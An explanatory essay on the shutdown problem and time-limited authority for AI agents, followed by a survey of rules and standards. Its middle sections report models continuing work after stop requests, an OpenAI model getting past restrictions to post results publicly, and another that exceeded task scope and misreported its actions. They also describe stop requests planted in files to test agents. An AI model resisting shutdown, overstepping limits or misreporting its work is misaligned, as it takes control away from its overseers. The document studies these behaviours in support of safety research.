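When the invoice agent's posting authority ends at 17:00, the accounting system refuses further entries whether or not the agent cooperates. The agent's conduct still matters, because it can try beforehand to get the deadline moved or arrange for something else to carry on afterward. This is part of what researchers call the shutdown problem, which is how to build an agent that works well and doesn't resist shutdown.

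### What a deadline gives an agent reason to do

Suppose training has produced an agent that chooses whatever gets the most invoices reconciled, however long that takes. On the last afternoon of its authority, it has 40 invoices left. An extension would help, so the agent has a reason to ask for one and to make the work sound more urgent than it is. It also has a reason to hurry, perhaps by skipping the search for duplicates. Or it could leave the remaining invoices to a scheduled job that will still be running tomorrow. The agent could do all this without any wish to survive, because more time would serve its goal.

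In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) examines the general version of this argument, which is that staying in operation is useful for many goals, so agents with very different goals may all avoid shutdown. Thorstad objects that an agent can have several goals at once, including respect for what people want, and that the argument doesn't show which one the agent would act on. An invoice agent that gave enough weight to the approver's end date would stop on that date.

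Putting an end date in the agent's goal removes some of its reasons to continue. If the agent counts only invoices reconciled by 31 December, it gains nothing from an extension or from a job that runs in January. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) lists such time-bounded goals among the proposed solutions to the shutdown problem. But the agent now has more reason to hurry, because an entry posted even a minute late doesn't count. It also still has a reason to resist early revocation. If the approver wants to stop it on 2 November, it stands to lose eight weeks of work that would have counted. And writing a date into the instructions doesn't guarantee that training has produced an agent whose choices follow it.

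### Making an agent indifferent

In 2015, Soares and colleagues described a "corrigible" agent, one that lets people correct it. In Thorstad's summary, the agent should tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it shouldn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should also tend to repair broken safety measures and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

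An early proposal, utility indifference, tries to cancel the agent's reason to resist. Utility is a score that ranks outcomes by which ones the agent would choose. As Cullen and colleagues explain the proposal, designers add a correction to the agent's utility so that shutting down is always worth exactly as much as continuing. The correction is

*C* = expected utility of continuing − expected utility of shutting down

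Suppose an agent has 40 invoices left to process, each worth 1, and stopping is worth 0. If the agent gets a correction of 40 when it stops, this makes up for the value of the unprocessed invoices, so it gains nothing by preventing the stop.

However, the agent also loses nothing if the stop button breaks, so it has no reason to repair the button, which Soares and colleagues wanted it to do. The correction must also stay exact. If ten more invoices arrive and the correction stays at 40, the agent again has a reason to resist shutdown. If the correction is too large, the agent has a reason to get itself shut down.

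Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, describes this kind of balance as a knife edge. Soares and colleagues and Thornley have each proved a theorem that, under some conditions that seem innocuous, an agent will rarely lack a preference about when it shuts down. Even if it starts with no preference between a short run and a long one, making the long run slightly better will lead it to prefer the long run.

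### The off-switch game

Uncertainty can give an agent a positive reason to allow shutdown. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, a robot can act at once and bypass human oversight, switch itself off, or let a person decide. The robot doesn't know how much the action is worth to the person. If that worth is *U* and switching off is worth zero, acting at once is worth the average of *U*. Letting the person decide is worth the average of max(*U*, 0), because a person who judges correctly allows the good actions and stops the bad ones.

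Suppose the invoice agent has prepared a batch of entries. It estimates an 80% chance that the batch is worth $100 to the company and a 20% chance that it will cost the company $200. Posting without review is worth $40 on average. Waiting for review is worth $80 on average, because the accountant will block a bad batch. The agent therefore gains $40 by leaving the decision to the accountant.

The result depends on the robot being uncertain and the person being reasonably rational. An agent that is certain the batch is good gains nothing by waiting, and will post it immediately if delay has any downside. The agent also has less reason to wait if the accountant misses bad batches. If the accountant approved every good batch but blocked only 13.6% of bad ones, the rate at which testers refused dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, the agent's gain from waiting would fall from $40 to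 about $5.

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues worked out the robot's choice for any pattern of beliefs and human error, and found that the choice depends on five statistics. They consider the distributions in the original model typically unrealistic.

The game fits revocation better than expiry. If the accountant stops the agent at 11:00, the agent has new evidence that something may be wrong. Thorstad uses this point against Thornley's theorem, arguing that a shutdown request is a credible sign that continuing could end badly and that an agent can care about honoring a request once somebody makes it. But a date chosen in October provides no such evidence about the invoices left on 31 December, so an agent that stops only when it learns of a problem might see little reason to stop then.

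*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds a shutdown command to a related model and treats the command as an emergency stop, whose value doesn't depend on the task. Under this approach, the agent should obey the command whether it has one invoice left to process or 40,000.

### No preference about how long to run

Thornley proposes training agents so that the length of their run doesn't affect what they choose. The agents would satisfy a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is one possible course of the agent's run, up to its shutdown. Under POST, an agent can prefer one trajectory to another of the same length but has no preference between trajectories of different lengths. Preference is defined only by behavior, so an agent prefers an option if it always chooses it and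 lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

An invoice agent that satisfied POST would prefer 40 invoices by 17:00 to 30 by 17:00. It would have no preference between 30 by 17:00 and either 60 or 6,000 by 19:00. No single scale of utility can represent these choices, because 60 and 6,000 would both have to score the same as 30, even though the agent prefers 6,000 by 19:00 to 60 by 19:00. POST avoids the knife edge because improving the longer run never makes the agent prefer it to the shorter one.

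An agent at work usually can't pick its own shutdown time, but it may be able to change the odds. Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions lead to a rule called Neutrality+. Take two options, *X* and *Y*, that leave the same finite set of run lengths possible. The agent chooses *X* if

Σ *u*(*X* | *l*) > Σ *u*(*Y* | *l*)

where *u*(*X* | *l*) is the utility of *X* if the run has length *l*, and the sum covers every possible length. The chance of each length doesn't appear in the rule, so the agent won't pay to change it.

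Suppose a supervisor may stop the agent at noon, and the agent could spend an hour talking them out of it:

| Choice | Invoices if stopped at noon | Invoices if stopped at 17:00 | Chance of a noon stop | Average | Neutrality+ sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep working | 10 | 40 | 50% | 25 | 50 |
| Argue for an hour first | 5 | 35 | 10% | 32 | 40 |

An agent that maximizes the average number of invoices argues with the supervisor, but one that follows Neutrality+ keeps working, because arguing would leave it with five fewer invoices however the day ends.

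### Training for neutrality

The training method is called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent repeats a small task in environments that look identical, and it can't observe or remember how long its earlier runs lasted. In round *i*, collecting a coin of value *c* earns

λᵉ × *c*/*m*, where *e* = *a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, *a* is the number of times the agent has already chosen this run length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *m* is the most coin value the agent could collect in a run of this length.

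When λ is 0.9 and two lengths are available, an agent that chose the long run in all four earlier rounds gets 0.81 times the basic reward for choosing it again, and would get about 1.23 times the basic reward for choosing the short run. The agent can't remember which length it has chosen less often, so its best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as it can.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) first showed that simple agents could learn this. Cullen and colleagues then trained neural-network agents to collect coins on small grids with a button that delays shutdown, and tested them on 200 grids they hadn't seen. Usefulness was the share of available coins the agent collected, given the run length it chose. A neutrality score of 1 meant that the agent chose each of two run lengths equally often. Under two training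 methods, the agents scored 0.74 and 0.75 on usefulness, and 0.75 and 0.77 on neutrality. They were 11% and 18% more useful than agents trained only to collect coins, possibly because choosing at random made them less likely to overfit the training grids.

The researchers also fine-tuned language models on written versions of the puzzles, with five possible answers each. They report maximum usefulness and a neutrality of 0.96. Choosing an answer is very different from working for hours with real tools, though. In another test, the models could accept a loss to influence when shutdown happened. Training lowered the average probability that they did this from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. A fully neutral agent would never do this, so the training carried over only partly.

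### Objections to neutral agents

Thorstad's main objection is that neutrality reduces performance. In one example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more, which would let it collect a second coin. A neutral agent presses the button only half the time, however many coins the longer run offers. The usefulness score does not reflect this loss because it compares each run only with the best run of the same length.

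Cullen and colleagues accept that counting total coins would be closer to what people usually mean by usefulness. But an agent that did well on that measure would always choose the longer run, and so might resist shutdown. For an agent with time-limited authority, losing some usefulness in this sense is acceptable because the approver is supposed to decide how long the agent works. The approver might still want to hear that one more day would finish the job, and an agent that is neutral about how long it runs has no reason of its own to spend time telling them.

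Another worry is that agents with gaps in their preferences can fall into a "money pump", a series of trades in which they pay for something they could have had for free. An agent that noticed this might fill the gaps and begin to care how long it runs. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid the bad trades by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers call this irrational, but Thornley argues that designers only need it to be possible.

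Neutrality also doesn't seem to stop an agent from arranging for its work to continue after shutdown. If the agent's preferences cover what happens after that point, among runs that end at 17:00 it would prefer one in which a scheduled job posts the rest overnight. Limits on delegated authority would have to prevent that.

Thornley presents POST as a third line of defense, after training agents to do what people want and training them to dislike resisting shutdown. The argument for POST is that it is simpler to teach, because a trainer can measure the length of a run directly, while whether an action counts as resistance depends on what people want.

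### Do language models stop when told to?

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* summarizes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for another problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, all released in 2025, avoided shutdown and continued in 88% to 95% of runs. When the models were told to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that clearer instructions on how to comply eliminated the behavior in three leading models. Thorstad concludes that the results are weak evidence about how agents behave when their operators make a clear request and give a reason for it.

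In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models on a wider range of work. They inserted stop requests at different points in recorded programming sessions and gave each model a way to check that the request came from its authorized operator. Across 63,000 trials, models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one benchmark, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real developers. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in all three.

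On Terminal-Bench 2, the benchmark with the highest rate, the researchers also ran the test without any means of checking the request. Separately, they planted 32 unauthorized stop requests in files and query results that each model read, where the right response was to continue:

| Model | Didn't comply, request could be checked | Didn't comply, no way to check | Stopped for a planted request (of 32) |
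|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

A model that ignores some genuine requests may be trying to avoid false ones, so operators should give agents a way to tell them apart. But a valid signature didn't always prevent failures. In the developers' sessions, 61% came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine.

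Some of the stated reasons match the incentives a deadline creates. Models wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. When no check was available, a warning that the token budget was almost gone, with an order to stop, produced the most failures, 20.6% on one benchmark and 31.1% on the other. (Tokens here are units of text, not access credentials.) After one such warning, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". These explanations may not reveal what caused the behavior.

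The failures were also easy to miss. On both benchmarks, most models that failed to comply issued the next command without refusing or asking for a delay. The trials began when a request arrived, so they don't show whether an agent would try to prevent someone from making one. Thornley is an author of both this study and the DReST experiments, and independent groups have yet to repeat either.

### Do agents know what time it is?

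An agent may also work past a deadline because it doesn't know the deadline has passed. A language model processes text and, as *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) explains, doesn't directly perceive how much time goes by. If the invoice agent waits two hours for a supplier's reply, the wait adds nothing to its conversation. Unless the software supplies a timestamp, the agent can't tell whether the reply took two hours or two seconds.

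Sehgal and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate under either a turn limit or a real-time limit in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*. The agents almost always reached a deal when the number of turns was limited. With a real-time limit, they often did much better when the software told them how much time remained. The agents could adapt to a deadline, but they often failed to keep track of it themselves.

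Other studies found problems with how models account for time when they act. *Empirical Characterization of Temporal Constraint Processing in LLMs* (2025) found that the models that failed its tests always recommended going ahead, without checking whether the deadline had passed. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) reports significant mismatches between agents' decisions to use a tool and people's sense of how much time had passed. Both tested models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

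Coding agents can often look up the time with a tool, so *AgentTime* (2026) tests whether agents with their usual tools can work for a requested length of time. It also describes a training method that rewards models for using their whole time budget, which would be a poor way to train an agent that should stop when it finishes early.

The simplest remedy is for the software to show the agent the current time and the mission's end time at each step, so that it can begin winding down in time. But agents' responses to budget warnings suggest that a countdown may also make some of them rush, so operators should test whether work quality drops near the end.

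### Persistence at OpenAI

Developers train agents to keep going when a task gets difficult, and this can conflict with stopping at a limit. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models generally stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, the user told it to post results only on an internal channel, but the benchmark's instructions asked for a public submission. The model got past its restrictions and posted the results publicly.

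OpenAI paused internal access and built new tests from the incidents. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept them behaving properly for longer. An end date is another instruction that a model could forget after days of work. The company added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session and can pause it, then restored limited access. By OpenAI's own account, the new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct when it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, and it judged everything they missed to be low in severity.

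In late September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond the scope of its task without checking with the user, and it didn't always accurately disclose what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It had also become less likely to leave difficult work unfinished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said balancing persistence with staying within scope was difficult, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

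In both cases, agents put a task ahead of a limit, with no evidence that they were trying to preserve themselves. That is enough to make an end date unreliable if it relies on the agent alone to observe it.

### Limits outside the agent and training within it

Expiry works even if an agent is stubborn or confused, or has lost track of the time. But limits enforced from outside the agent can have gaps, and someone has to act when one fails. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training reached a public chatbot although it was supposed to be offline. A monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. At two calls a second, an agent could make 18,000 calls in two and a half hours.

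Training affects what the agent does while its permissions are still valid. The accounting system can't detect whether the agent rushed its last ten entries or exaggerated the urgency of an extension. A wind-down grant also relies on the agent to cancel the right entries and report honestly.

Even a well-trained agent needs the outside limit. Suppose the company stops each of its 40 agents once a day, and the agents fail to comply 1.4% of the time, the average rate in the developers' sessions. If the company relied only on the agents to stop themselves, about four stops a week would fail. With token expiry, those agents would still lose access to the accounts.

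## Which rules and standards call for time limits?

The company in the invoice example chose its agent's end date itself. Official bodies in Singapore and the United States now recommend temporary access for AI agents, but their recommendations are voluntary. Binding time limits are easier to find in older fields, including the law on land mines.

### Guidance for software agents

The clearest recommendation comes from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (version 1.5, 20 May 2026) advises that an agent's authorizations should generally be "scoped, time- or session-bound, non-transferable". It sets no maximum period, so a one-year authorization would qualify. Limiting an authorization to a session may also be a weak restriction, because agent software can save a session and resume it the next morning.

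Compliance with Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. Organizations therefore check their own compliance. IMDA suggests they track how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly those people decide, since few rejections and fast decisions may mean people are approving actions without reading them. A company could apply both measures to renewals of an agent's authority.

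The framework also partly covers how control returns to people. It recommends procedures for taking a malfunctioning agent offline, and it recommends that organizations help employees maintain their basic professional skills.

Kroehl (2026), in *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)*, cites this advice in support of a stricter format, a signed record of an agent's permissions that must include a start time and an end time. In the draft's example, an agent may book travel between 10:00 and 18:00 on one day and spend up to $500 per transaction. Kroehl describes the format as aligned with "regulatory requirements" from Singapore, but the guidance is voluntary. The draft is an individual proposal too, so its end time is mandatory only for those who adopt the format. The end date in the OAuth Mission draft is also mandatory only for adopters, and AAuth has no end date.

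In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) moved from asking questions to setting out principles during 2026. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) whether an agent's identity should last only as long as its task and how organizations should revoke the agent's keys, but they proposed no time limit.

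NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August, argued that short-lived agents need equally short-lived credentials and authorizations. It criticized permanent access keys, which work for anyone who finds them. It also warned of approval fatigue, which short grants would worsen if each renewal required another prompt.

On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. Six weeks later, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out ten principles for managing agents' identities. Together they keep an agent's access minimal, temporary and revocable, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology don't fully meet all ten. It plans demonstrations and a voluntary practice guide.

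In the US, NIST, NSA and CISA also issued ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents bypass controls during training or evaluation. The steps include shutting down the behavior and confirming containment before agents resume work, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. This is a form of revalidation, but it applies after an incident rather than at the scheduled end of a mission.

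A NIST workshop in May identified credential revocation, which cuts off an agent's access, as an area that needs more attention, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Participants noted that isolating one computer may not contain an agent that can reach several connected services.

### The EU's oversight duty

Article 14 of the EU AI Act (2024) sets binding rules for how people supervise high-risk AI systems, but it doesn't limit how long those systems may run. Providers must design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to disregard or reverse a system's output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

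The Act does more to help people take back control. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority. The accountant who took over the invoices on 4 January needed all three. But neither article requires a record of unfinished work at handover. Article 14 also sets no minimum time for a person to respond, whereas UN Regulation 157 generally gives a driver at least ten seconds.

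Whether the duty applies depends on what the system is for. Software that screens job applicants is normally high-risk, but software that reconciles supplier invoices isn't on the Act's list. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements, including this duty, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date covers listed uses such as recruitment, and the later one covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as toys and elevators.

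Providers of most listed systems will assess their own compliance. National authorities can investigate them. For a large company, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 5 of the same Act does contain a time limit. Police who want to use live facial recognition in public places, for one of the few purposes the Act permits, need authorization from a court or an independent authority. In each case, that body may approve only the period, area and group of people that are strictly necessary. In an emergency, police can start without authorization but must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results.

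### Expiry dates on a buyer's mandate

A person who sends an agent shopping may not be there when it pays, so they have to approve the purchase in advance. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in September 2025, records this approval in signed mandates. In that first version, an intent mandate describes what the agent may buy while the user is away, and a cart mandate covers specific items at a specific price. Both the intent mandate and the cart must have an expiry time.

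Suppose a buyer on Monday asks an agent for two concert tickets for at most $300 in total, with an AP2 intent mandate that expires on Friday. On Wednesday, a seller offers a pair for $280 and holds the price for 15 minutes. The Friday limit protects the buyer from a purchase they no longer want, and the 15-minute limit protects the seller from having to honor an old price. AP2 is an open specification, not a law. Whoever creates the mandate decides how long it lasts, and the businesses handling the payment check it.

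Card networks also use expiry times, though not always on the buyer's approval. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol (2025), an agent signs its requests to a merchant with a creation time and an expiry time, which makes it harder for a thief to reuse an old request. The buyer may still have approved the purchase weeks before the agent signed the request, and may have changed their mind since.

One case study in Singapore's framework has a tighter arrangement. As Kroehl describes it, a person issues the agent a new credential before each work cycle. The credential lists the records the agent may use, the constraints on it and a maximum amount. This limits the use of old approvals but requires a person's attention every cycle.

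When a mandate expires, the agent can't make new purchases, but the buyer doesn't get back money it has already spent. AP2's intent mandate lets a buyer insist on refundable items, which helps if the agent chooses badly. Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer at K&L Gates, says credit card regulations currently provide the legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that she expects agents will need their own regulation if people are to trust them in the long term.

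### Weapons that outlast the decision to use them

Governments have debated time limits longest in the area of weapons. Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without that person choosing each one. In its 2021 position, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or designed to attack people. For all other autonomous weapons, it called for limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations in which armed forces use them. It also asked for human supervision, with time to intervene and deactivate the weapon.

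Duration and area matter together because the person who activates the weapon has to judge who might be harmed. A weapon that travels at 60 kilometers an hour can be 10 kilometers away after ten minutes and 60 after an hour. In that time, the area it could reach grows 36 times larger, and civilians have longer to move into it. The ICRC's position sets no maximum in minutes or kilometers, since a limit that is acceptable at sea might be reckless in a town.

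Countries discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. In 2023, the treaty's group of governmental experts said countries should, where necessary, limit the duration, area and scale of these weapons' operations, but the group's reports aren't binding.

The treaty's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. Countries instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The ICRC called this a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations a month earlier. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules on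 a fairly short timetable, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Decisions under the treaty require consensus, so one country can block them.

The same treaty already sets binding time limits for mines. Under its Amended Protocol II (1996), no more than 10% of antipersonnel mines scattered by aircraft, artillery or rockets may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that disables it by exhausting an essential part, such as a battery. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

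In a field of 10,000 mines, the protocol allows up to 1,000 to fail to self-destruct in the first 30 days, and up to ten to still work after 120 days. If 1,000 do fail, the backup must disable at least 99% of them to leave no more than ten.

A battery running out is the closest physical equivalent of a token expiring. The governments that wrote the protocol planned for the possibility that this mechanism would fail, and they set numerical limits on failure. None of the guidance for software agents has such limits.

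The protocol sets no number of days for other scattered mines, such as those aimed at vehicles. As far as feasible, these must stop working once they no longer serve the military purpose they were laid for. This ties their authority to the task, which raises the same difficulty as in software because a mine can't detect whether its purpose has ended. In practice, it has to rely on a timer instead.

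A mine that has stopped working still contains explosive, so parties must record where and when they scattered the mines and their self-destruct period. They must also clear minefields or keep them safe once active hostilities end. These duties provide a handover record and make a named party responsible for finishing the work. Enforcement is weaker, because governments report on their own compliance each year and the protocol has no inspectors.

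Many governments decided that these limits were not enough. The Mine Ban Convention (1997) prohibits antipersonnel mines whether or not they self-destruct, because a mine can kill a civilian before it self-destructs.

### The rules compared

| Instrument | What it limits in time | Binding? | Who checks | Return of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | Agents' authorizations, with no set period | No | The organization itself | Partly: taking agents offline, maintaining skills |
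| NIST's ten principles | Agents' access, with no set period | No | The organization itself | People step in when risks are high |
| Kroehl's envelope | Each authorization, with start and end times | Only for adopters | The service receiving the request | Not its purpose |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Nothing | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers, then national authorities | Yes: stopping safely, reversing output |
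| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Police use of live facial recognition, case by case | Yes | A court or independent authority | Deletion of data if authorization fails |
| AP2 | Buyers' mandates and sellers' offers | Only for adopters | Businesses handling the payment | Optional refund condition |
| ICRC position on weapons | Duration of use, with no set period | No | Nobody yet | Supervision and timely deactivation |
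| Amended Protocol II | Scattered antipersonnel mines: 30 and 120 days | Yes, for its parties | Governments themselves | Records and clearance |

### Should the law require an end date?

One argument for a general requirement to set time limits is that organizations may neglect to retire agents. Most of those in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey had no formal process for doing so, and an end date works even when everyone has forgotten the agent. A forgotten agent may also harm outsiders, for example by leaking suppliers' bank details. The suppliers couldn't have prevented the leak, and the company has too little reason to be careful because others bear the harm. Finally, the rule would be easy to audit, because an inspector can see whether a credential has an end date without predicting how the agent will behave.

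That ease is also a weakness, because a company could comply by setting every end date to 2099 or renewing automatically. A fixed maximum would rule out such distant end dates, but no single limit suits all agents. Thirty days is far too long for a coding agent that can delete a live database, and it may be needlessly short for one that only reads a public weather feed.

Paperwork would also grow with the number of agents. If the law required a person to renew each agent every 30 days, and each review took two minutes, a company with 10,000 agents would need about 333 hours of reviews a month, or roughly two full-time employees. Such repetitive work can lead people to approve renewals without checking them carefully. Some agents also can't safely stop on a fixed date.

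These objections are convincing against setting the same time limit for every agent, but less convincing against a duty that depends on risk. Companies can already sort work by risk. Dayos, an automation company that IMDA presents as a case study, grades IT requests by how serious an error would be, whether it could be undone and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent resolves password resets alone, needs an engineer's approval for moderately risky changes and may not touch security settings.

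A law could use similar grades. For agents that can move money, delete records or control equipment, it could require an end date suited to the task, a recorded reason for each renewal, and a named person able to take over. The requirement for live facial recognition shows that lawmakers can require a time limit without setting its length. Outside approval of every grant would be impractical, though, because companies may run thousands of agents, while police make few facial recognition requests. Regulators would have to inspect samples and check whether end dates exist and whether renewals are ever refused.
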